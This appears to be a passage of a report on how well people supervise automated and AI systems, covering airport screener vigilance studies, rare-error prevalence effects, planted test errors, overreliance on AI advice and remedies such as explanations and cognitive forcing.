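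European rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that this limit is thought to come from vigilance research rather than studies of X-ray inspection. Airports can test whether screeners' attention fades by using threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. It records whether the screener reports the weapon, then tells the screener whether they were right.

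Meuter and Lacherez used such records in 2016 to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners inspected no more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate was stable. At higher loads it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of threats missed more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes what appears to be the same result but says that the decline began after ten minutes.

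In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners inspect images for 60 minutes in a simulation. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group. The breaks reduced distress, which is a good reason to offer them anyway.

The 2023 study tested this at an international airport for four months, randomly assigning screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20. The analysis covered 22 screeners in the long-session group and 19 in the 20-minute group, who together inspected 436,512 images. In long sessions, the hit rate fell significantly only when the load was high, which applied to about 15% of images. On average, the long-session group caught 85.5% of the planted threats and the 20-minute group caught 85.7%. With so few screeners, this comparison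 could easily have missed a difference of 4 percentage points.

These were also favourable conditions for staying alert. Screeners in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired, and they recorded ending 129 of 1,170 sessions for reasons of their own. If people stop when their attention fades, the data from the later minutes of long sessions come mainly from people who still feel fresh. The average session lasted 35 minutes, so there is less evidence about the full hour. The screeners worked in a quiet room away from passengers, and the software gave them the kind of feedback that had helped Mackworth's observers. A company that expects similar results from its reviewers should offer similar conditions.

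A much larger dataset suggests that detection is not quite stable. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 decisions on planted threats by 1,482 screeners. Within ordinary sessions of up to 25 minutes, the hit rate fell a little even when the load was low, and faster when it was high. The paper's model implies a fall of roughly 1 percentage point over a session at an average load. Differences between screeners were far larger. In the same model, a screener one standard deviation below average would catch about 80% of the threats, and one equally far above average would catch 92%. An airport would therefore gain more from better selection and training of screeners than from adjusting the length of their sessions.

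Performance may change more over several hours. Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, in *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, analysed data from 66 screeners who worked without breaks for four hours or 1,000 images. Hits and false alarms both fell, with no measurable change in sensitivity, and people spent less time searching each image. The screeners in the 2023 field study also sped up as a session went on. This doesn't fit well with the theory that attention runs out with use, as willpower was supposed to in ego depletion, because someone with less attention available should need more time per image. The screeners seem instead to have saved effort by searching less thoroughly, so a company should watch for reviewers who are getting faster.

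### Are these limits inescapable?

Sharpe and Tyndall are more pessimistic. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, they argue that no human can be perfectly vigilant, because attention rises and falls several times a second and the brain needs to disengage from a task periodically. They cite research, including Sharpe's own, in which lifeguards became significantly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within 10 minutes, regardless of experience. Training and stimulants can improve attention, they say, but even elite soldiers and experienced meditators have lapses. They would have machines do continuous monitoring and people do work that needs judgement.

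Sharpe and Tyndall are surely right that nobody can attend perfectly, and the screener studies are consistent with that. A screener who misses 14% of planted threats throughout an hour is far from perfect but isn't getting worse. Momentary lapses matter less for screeners because the bag is still there a second later. Lifeguards can't pause what they are watching, so the lifeguard results are a better guide to jobs such as watching a robot or a coding agent act in real time. Sharpe and Tyndall also cite work suggesting that industrial operators can keep direct control for up to 45 minutes before the decline becomes significant, which is hard to reconcile with a rapid decline in every job.

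Their remedy, having a machine do the monitoring, creates a difficulty that they partly acknowledge. Somebody still has to notice when the machine fails, and the better the machine is, the less often it fails.

### Rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

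Follow-up experiments by Wolfe's group in 2007 traced the effect to people's criterion for reporting a target. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects, but they were less willing to report one and also raised fewer false alarms. Several attempts to get them to adopt a better criterion failed. An older vigilance experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun fits this explanation. They had people look for an oversized disk in a row of six and varied the share of rows that contained one from 2% to 36%. Both hits and false alarms increased as targets became more common.

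Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of the misses were motor errors, because people who have pressed "no" dozens of times in a row may press it again before they have finished looking. When the researchers let people correct their previous answer, the prevalence effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then tested harder, baggage-like images, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button for approvals is therefore worth having, but it will probably help people correct only some of their errors.

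Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, 125 newly trained American airport officers were better at finding threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. In the same year, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe described adding known cases to the normal workload of a breast cancer screening service, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the cases in a session where half the patients had cancer. Working conditions also differed between the two settings, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap.

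In an apparent exception, Gur and colleagues found in 2003 that varying the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. But they measured sensitivity, or how well radiologists could distinguish normal from abnormal images, and a change in criterion could leave that unchanged. In the 2020 simulation, Buser and colleagues also found that prevalence shifted professional screeners' criterion. They warn that the usual formula for d′ is not the best measure for this task because it assumes that images with and without targets vary equally. A measure without that assumption worked better.

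### Why better AI makes review harder

Return to the bank employee, with the morning's sensitivity of 2.68. Suppose the employee wants to make as few mistakes as possible and regards a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. The best cutoff is then

d′ ÷ 2 + ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm. As errors become rarer, p falls and the best cutoff rises. The table compares two AI systems over 100,000 recommendations.

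| | Wrong 1 time in 10 | Wrong 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10,000 | 100 |
| Best cutoff | 2.16 | 3.92 |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 11% |
| Errors missed | about 3,010 | about 89 |
| Good recommendations flagged | about 1,380 | 4 or 5 |

The employee is no more tired or careless with the better system. Keeping the old cutoff would catch 70 of the 100 errors but raise about 1,540 false alarms, or 22 for each error caught. Few people will keep raising objections that are wrong that often, especially if each one delays a customer.

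The better system is still much safer overall, since 89 errors get through instead of 3,010. But the bank could overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. If it measured a 70% hit rate with the old system and assumed that rate would hold, it would expect 30 errors to get through, about a third of the real number.

The two mistakes are often not equally bad. If missing an error is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff for the better system drops to 2.20, and the employee should catch about 69% of errors while raising roughly 20 false alarms for each error caught. Reviewers will work this way only if their manager wants those false alarms and doesn't count them as poor performance.

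Real people may not adjust as far as the formula suggests. Wolfe's volunteers still found 70% of targets when targets appeared 1 time in 100. The closest evidence for rarer targets comes from a 2014 analysis by Mitroff and Biggs of millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Players found about 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of items that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, even though other forbidden items were common enough to give them good reason to keep looking. A reviewer of a highly reliable AI system would have less reason to look. The system's few remaining errors may also be subtler, which would reduce the reviewer's sensitivity as well.

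An employee who checks 100 recommendations a day would see about ten errors a day from the worse system and about one every two working weeks from the better one.

### A single failure

Two experiments from the 1990s tested how well people monitor automation that almost always works. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that, after about 20 minutes, people were much worse at spotting failures when an automated system's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people spotted failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

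*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested people with automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group in a flight simulator kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel while an automated system handled the engines. Another group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

People who did all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the automation's failure than at noticing engine faults when they controlled the engines by hand. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than when it came in the last 10. Detection also declined over time in the simple vigilance task, but not among people who only monitored the engines.

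These experiments are small by current standards, and a single failure yields only one hit or miss per person. Still, their results consistently indicate that competing work is a large part of the problem. A developer who supervises a coding agent while answering email is in the position of the group that did worst. People with one fairly complex task showed no decline, which fits the stable results from airport screeners, who have little else to do while they inspect a bag.

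If undivided attention is impractical, the system can occasionally hand the work back to the person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when the division of work between person and machine changed during the session. Changes that followed a fixed model and changes that depended on how well the person was doing helped about equally.

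### Planting known errors

Airports use threat image projection partly to counteract the prevalence effect. Real bombs almost never appear, but the software typically adds an image of a threat to 1–4% of bag scans. In the 2023 field study, the long-session group saw one in about 2% of scans, or roughly one every six or seven minutes.

A bank could do the same by planting 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. For the employee in the table, this would raise the share of errors from 0.1% to about 2%. If the employee adjusted to the new rate and couldn't tell planted errors from real ones, the formula predicts that the share of real errors caught would rise from 11% to 46%. The employee would also raise about 270 more false alarms per 100,000 recommendations and spend time on the planted cases.

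Planting errors also lets the bank estimate an employee's hit rate, which it can't do any other way. In a month of 2,000 recommendations, the employee would see about two real errors, and if they missed both, nobody might find out. The same month would include 40 planted errors. If the employee caught 34, the estimated hit rate would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 93%. That interval is too wide to rank individual reviewers after one month, but the average for a team of ten would be fairly precise. The bank should also count false alarms, or it won't know whether a falling hit rate means lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion.

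Short training sessions have better experimental support than planting errors steadily throughout the work. In the 2007 experiments, brief practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a good criterion when targets became rare again and feedback stopped. The 125 airport officers also found more threats at low prevalence after a block in which half the bags contained one. They always did the blocks in the same order, so general practice could explain some of the improvement. A bank could try both training sessions and planted errors, perhaps by starting each shift with ten minutes of cases in which half the recommendations are wrong.

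Planted errors help only if they resemble real ones. If every planted case has an obviously impossible income, reviewers will learn to look for impossible incomes, and a high score won't show whether they can catch subtler mistakes. The smartphone data suggest that people still miss a rare kind of error even when they see plenty of common ones, so the planted set should include the unusual failures that the bank fears most. Each planted case also has to be removed from the queue afterwards. In the field study, the airport rescreened every bag whose image had contained a planted threat, because the planted image could have distracted the screener from a real threat. A bank would need a similar safeguard so that a planted bad loan never reaches a customer, even if the reviewer approves it.

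## How often do people accept wrong advice from an AI system?

Published rates of overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, range from about 2% to 80%. The range is wide partly because people behave differently in different tasks and partly because researchers count different things. Even a reviewer who is rested, attentive and used to seeing errors can approve a wrong answer because an AI system recommended it.

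### Why agreement does not measure overreliance

Suppose three bank employees each review the same 100 loan recommendations from an AI system, 20 of which are wrong. They judged the same cases without the AI system some months earlier, so the bank knows which mistakes they make on their own.

| | Employee A | Employee B | Employee C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 78 | 68 | 68 |
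| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Total agreement with the system, out of 100 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Wrong recommendations the employee would have matched alone | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Extra errors with the system | 2 | 12 | 2 |

All three agree with the system 84 times, but A catches most of its errors while B and C accept 80% of them. Of the 20 cases the system gets wrong, B would have judged 16 correctly alone, so the system accounts for 12 of B's errors. C would have got 14 wrong anyway, so removing the system would barely help C.

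A useful measure of overreliance is therefore the share of wrong AI answers a person accepts minus the share they would have given without the AI. The difference is 60 percentage points for B and 10 each for A and C.

Researchers can find out what people would have answered alone by asking them before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a common way to score the results, in which overreliance means starting with a right answer and switching to wrong advice. If a person's first answer already matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on it. Answering first may also lead people to defend their answer, and many products show the AI's answer straight away. Researchers can instead have a randomly chosen group work without AI. This avoids the early commitment, but it shows only the net number of answers the AI changed, not which people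 changed theirs.

### From cockpits to mammograms

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it against other evidence, first attracted attention in aviation. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. Some used an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

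Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed this in 1999 with a study of students doing a simplified flight task. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right, and they sometimes followed it even when their instruments clearly contradicted it, which researchers call an error of commission. They also made errors of omission, missing problems that the aid failed to flag. They responded to 59% of those problems, compared with 97% among students who had no aid.

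In the best-known medical experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps overstate overreliance, which should be measured against the same radiologists' accuracy when reading alone. That accuracy would have fallen somewhere between the two figures.

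No large preregistered project appears to have repeated the original cockpit experiments, so their exact error rates rest on small samples. The general finding has much broader support, including a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and other fields. According to the summary of that review in Ethical Psychology (2026), wrong advice from medical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If clinicians working alone would have been wrong 20% of the time, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%, which is a real harm but far smaller than the gap in the mammogram experiment.

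*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 newer studies with 19,774 participants and finds that automation bias also occurs with modern AI systems. Reviews like these inherit any publication bias in the studies they cover, so the preregistered experiments of 2026 are the better test. Those experiments also found that wrong advice makes people less accurate than they would have been alone.

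### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, including a small extra online sample. Participants attempted seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer comes to mind quickly but is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

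In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone in a laboratory and 238 could consult a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short explanation. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77% compared with 65% for people who worked alone.

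Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time.

That figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because people who worked alone also got 54% of the puzzles wrong, often with the same tempting answer that the chatbot gave. Across all puzzles, having a wrong chatbot available lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If it made a difference only on the 52.8% of puzzles where people opened the chat, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So in 100 consultations, people accepted about 80 wrong answers but made only about 27 more errors than they would have alone.

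Shaw and Nave report a large effect, a Cohen's h of 0.81. Cohen's h measures the difference between two percentages, on roughly the same scale as Cohen's d. But they compare puzzles where the chatbot was right with puzzles where it was wrong, so the figure combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The harm by itself, measured against working alone, is about 0.30.

The term "cognitive surrender" describes people adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. The experiments behind it recorded what people answered and whether they opened the chat, which is weak evidence of how hard they thought. Someone who worked on the puzzle for two minutes, settled on the wrong answer of 10 cents, and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered.

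### What happens when accuracy pays

In their third experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave encouraged half the participants to be careful by giving them 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and by telling them immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92.2% compared with 87.6%.

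Rejections may have doubled partly because people in this group were much better at the puzzles, and someone who has solved a puzzle can easily see that the chatbot is wrong. On one puzzle without the chatbot, 64.2% of this group found the answer, compared with 42.4% of the control group. To find out whether people had become less vulnerable to bad advice, we need to compare each group's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong with its accuracy without the chatbot.

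A second set of experiments allows the same comparison for payment without feedback. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. Those in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The AI answer appeared automatically in the fourth study, while people had to request it in the others.

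| Experiment | Reward for accuracy | Right without AI | Right with wrong AI advice | Share of otherwise right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | None | 45.8% | 31.5% | 31% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | None | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | None | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | Payment | 27% | 16% | 41% |
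| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4 | None | 27% | 7% | 74% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4 | Payment | 27% | 14% | 48% |

In the puzzle experiment, wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by almost the same proportion in both groups, compared with what they would have got right alone. Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles, but there is no sign that they made people less vulnerable to the chatbot. The baselines come from a single puzzle per person, so the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in vulnerability.

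In the film experiments, payment reduced the damage, but people still lost almost half of their right answers. The losses were larger than in the puzzle experiments, probably because people consulted the AI more and could not work out details such as the colour of a uniform by reasoning. Without payment, participants in Study 3 requested advice on 5.3 of the six questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues mainly studied how often people admitted that they didn't know. In their first study, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. Payment raised the second figure only slightly in later studies, to between 2% and 8%. A company that asks reviewers to flag cases they are unsure about may therefore get fewer flags once an AI answer is available, even if the answer is bad.

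### Why published rates differ so much

A preregistered study of a more ordinary task found a rate between the extremes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with help from a system that was right 75% of the time. When participants saw only the system's overall advice, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. When it also showed and explained separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, they overrode 35.4%.

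People seem far less willing to change their minds in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a correct judgement, people switched only 20% of the time. In five of the ten datasets, the same people had judged the same cases with and without advice.

The lowest rate comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams answered questions with help from AI systems. When a team's first answer was right, AI advice misled it 1.7% of the time. The rate rose to more than 10% when several AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

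| Source | What the percentage counts | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Wrong answers from a chatbot that the person chose to consult | 80% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Wrong advice about car prices, with no extra detail | 56% |
| Berger and colleagues | Wrong advice that contradicted the person's own correct judgement | 20% |
| *AI, Take the Wheel* | All occasions on which a team was right at first | 1.7% |

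The top two rows include people who would have made the same mistake without the AI, while the bottom two exclude them. The last row also seems to include cases where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. Someone who opens a chatbot for help is also less likely to have an answer in mind than someone who has just given one. Both the 1.7% and the 80% are accurate quotations from the research, so a vendor or a critic could cite whichever figure supports their case.

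### Conversations are harder to score

All of these experiments have right answers and a clear moment when the person accepts or rejects the advice, but most uses of a chatbot have neither. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* why the usual measures then fail. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their first answer to match the advice. "Weight of advice" is how far they move a numerical estimate towards it, which also captures anchoring. Neither works well for a user who spends an hour drafting a business plan with a chatbot, accepts the structure it suggests, rejects half its claims and adopts its framing of the problem.

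The team suggests measuring how much of the AI's text survives in the final version, and whether people click on its sources. These measures are practical but can't identify overreliance on their own. A programmer who keeps 390 of 400 lines from a coding agent has relied on it heavily, but whether that was a mistake depends on how good those lines are. Similarly, people who never check the sources of a chatbot that is nearly always right may be using their time well.

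Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so a user who relied on a chatbot and failed to reach their goal would count as having overrelied. This helps with questions that have no single right answer, but it doesn't separate bad advice from bad luck, since a person can follow excellent career advice and still not get the job. The team's suggestion of controlled studies is more useful for companies. These studies would include planted errors, like the planted threats in baggage screening.

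The same paper says that reports of harm are still mostly isolated cases and that direct evidence about overreliance on language models is limited. It attributes this partly to poor measurement. That is plausible, but without better measurements, the problem could equally be smaller than the team fears.

### Why do people accept wrong answers?

People may accept a wrong answer because checking takes effort, because they overestimate how often the AI is right, or because they lack the skill to see that it is wrong. They may also have sensibly decided that checking is not worth the time. These explanations call for different remedies. For example, paying a reviewer to be careful won't help if the reviewer can't read a balance sheet.

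Paying people is the most direct test of whether they accept AI advice to save effort. The film experiments gave people no feedback, so payment came with no new information about the AI's accuracy. People who were paid still requested its advice less often, and more of their answers were right. Effort or care must therefore explain part of the problem. But time pressure, which makes careful thought harder, did not lead people to follow more wrong advice, as this explanation predicts it would. In the second experiment by Shaw and Nave, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, and people with unlimited time followed 74.6%.

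There is good evidence that people also misjudge accuracy. Participants in the second film study rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average when they had AI advice and no payment, but about 10% of their answers were right. In the car experiment, people followed the system more when it showed that its two assessments agreed, although it was right 75% of the time either way. People misjudge their own performance too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems with an AI model. Their scores rose by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

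Feedback should correct such beliefs, and people who received it in the puzzle experiment rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers. But they also followed its right answers slightly more often, whereas they would have followed them less if they had learned only that the chatbot was unreliable. Their better puzzle-solving explains this pattern more easily than a change in trust does. Shaw and Nave always combined feedback with payment, so their experiment can't show what either would do alone.

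More skilled people tend to follow wrong AI advice less often. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, 66.0% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5% of the online workers' answers. Both groups did better on the same questions without AI suggestions. In the first puzzle experiment, people with higher scores on an intelligence test were also less likely to follow the chatbot's errors. These comparisons are not randomised, and experts may also care more about the task. But even the tutors were wrong on about two thirds of the questions where the AI was wrong, so a company cannot assume that hiring experts solves the problem.

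Accepting advice unchecked can also be the right policy. Suppose a check costs a bank $8 of an employee's time and catches 70% of errors, and each missed error costs $2,000. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a check saves $14 on average, which is more than it costs. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it saves $1.40, which is less than it costs. An employee who then accepted every recommendation would accept 100% of the wrong ones, but would still be serving the bank well on ordinary loans.

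People with access to the chatbot in the puzzle experiment did slightly better overall than people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. Its correct advice raised accuracy by 25 points, while its wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14. On those figures, access would have done net harm only if the chatbot had been wrong on more than about 64% of puzzles.

This defence works less well for the film questions, where the AI was nearly always wrong. Participants had no way to know that, and their experience with other chatbots may have given them good reason to trust this one. But if they had already been doing what they thought best, a small payment should not have made them ask for less advice. Some of them evidently had doubts but acted on them only when money was involved.

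Effort saving and misjudged accuracy both have reasonable support as explanations. In the film experiments, misjudged accuracy is the more likely reason that people still lost so many right answers when they were paid. An experiment that varied payment, feedback and the AI's stated accuracy independently would separate the two explanations much better.

### When people reject good advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm that would outperform them or another person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed people forecasts by a statistical model, a human or both. People who saw the model make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even if they also saw it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

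In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found what looks like the reverse, with people moving their estimates further towards advice they thought came from an algorithm than towards advice they thought came from a person. Much of the difference may be because their participants generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The kind of mistake seems to matter too. In later experiments, people avoided a model more after an obvious mistake than after an equally large one that was harder to spot, and they responded similarly to a person who made an obvious mistake.

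The type of task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not need to be tailored to an individual, as in forecasting sales. They preferred humans when they thought AI was less capable. In another meta-analysis, of 440 effects among 76,142 people, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21), which they think is often an artefact of how researchers study the question.

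Attitudes like these do not reliably predict what people will do with an answer already on the screen. A customer may say they would rather have a human adviser and then copy a chatbot's answer into a form. People are more likely to avoid AI advice when they choose an adviser in advance, have seen the AI fail badly, or already have their own answer. They are more likely to rely on it too much when they have no answer yet and the error looks plausible. Confidence can lead to avoidance or overreliance, depending on what people are confident in. Koch cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken.

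*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined students' conversations with ChatGPT in ordinary use. It found 13 cases in which a student followed an incorrect suggestion and 46 in which a student ignored a correct one and answered wrongly. ChatGPT may have made more correct suggestions than incorrect ones, so these counts don't show that students were too sceptical.

The datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled allow a fairer comparison. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion, applies here too if following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. With a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, sensitivity (d′) is only about 0.43. People were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they also demanded a lot of evidence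 before changing their minds.

In 1,000 typical cases from these datasets, the AI would rightly contradict the person about 210 times and wrongly about 130 times. People would reject about 139 of the 210 corrections and accept about 26 of the 130 errors. A bank whose staff behaved like this would make about five times as many mistakes by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice, but it would find this out only if it counted both. If approving a bad loan costs far more than refusing a good one, though, some of the staff's reluctance to follow the AI may be worth keeping.

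## Which remedies for overreliance on AI work?

Suppose a bank's staff accept too many wrong recommendations from an AI system. The bank could explain the system's reasoning, make staff think before they see its answer, display its confidence, or train them on its mistakes. Several of these remedies have reduced overreliance in experiments, but people can accept fewer wrong answers just by accepting fewer answers overall.

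### Counting both kinds of mistake

A bank's AI makes 1,000 loan recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Without any remedy, staff accept 80% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones. The bank tries two remedies, and each cuts acceptance of wrong recommendations to 60%.

| | No remedy | Remedy that makes staff warier | Remedy that helps staff spot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
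| Right recommendations rejected, out of 900 | 45 | 135 | 45 |
| Total mistakes | 125 | 195 | 105 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.39 |

Wariness does not make staff better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. It stops them from accepting 20 wrong recommendations but causes them to reject 90 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The two remedies would look equally good in a study that measured only overreliance, because it would not count the right recommendations that staff rejected.

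### Explanations

Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Early results like this one disappointed researchers, who had hoped that people who could see the system's reasons would notice the bad ones.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that these explanations had been too much work to check. Checking an AI's calorie estimate for every ingredient in a meal, for example, takes about as long as estimating the calories without help. The researchers predicted that explanations would help when checking the AI's answer was much easier than doing the task.

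To test this, they asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, the highlighted route reduced overreliance and improved overall accuracy. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves.

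The team preregistered these experiments and replicated the large-maze effect in a later one with 114 new participants. Most remedies have a weaker record, although the same researchers ran both tests. They also predicted an effect in the medium mazes but did not find one, so we can't yet tell from the theory how hard a task must be before explanations help.

A route through a wall is also an unusually obvious error. If an AI system recommends a loan because the borrower earns $90,000, an employee can check that figure against a payslip in seconds, but a fluent paragraph about the borrower's "strong profile" gives the employee nothing to check. Vasconcelos says in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that few techniques produce explanations that take much less work to verify than doing the task by hand.

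Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, counted both kinds of mistake. They gave 80 people logic questions from a law school admissions test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
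| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation written by an AI model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI-written explanations improved both measures, as a good remedy should. They were also the only kind of support that made people more accurate than the AI alone. But each group had only 20 people, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.9 or larger. The reported advantage was larger than that, equivalent to an 86% chance that someone with an AI-written explanation would outscore someone without one. Small psychology studies have often overestimated effects, so a larger test would probably find a smaller advantage.

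The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. The explanation raised people's confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Explanations that people can't use to check an answer may therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

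### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept an AI answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before acting on a first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note about its confidence. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

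When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it had named 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time if there was a forcing step. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The last row is an approximation calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
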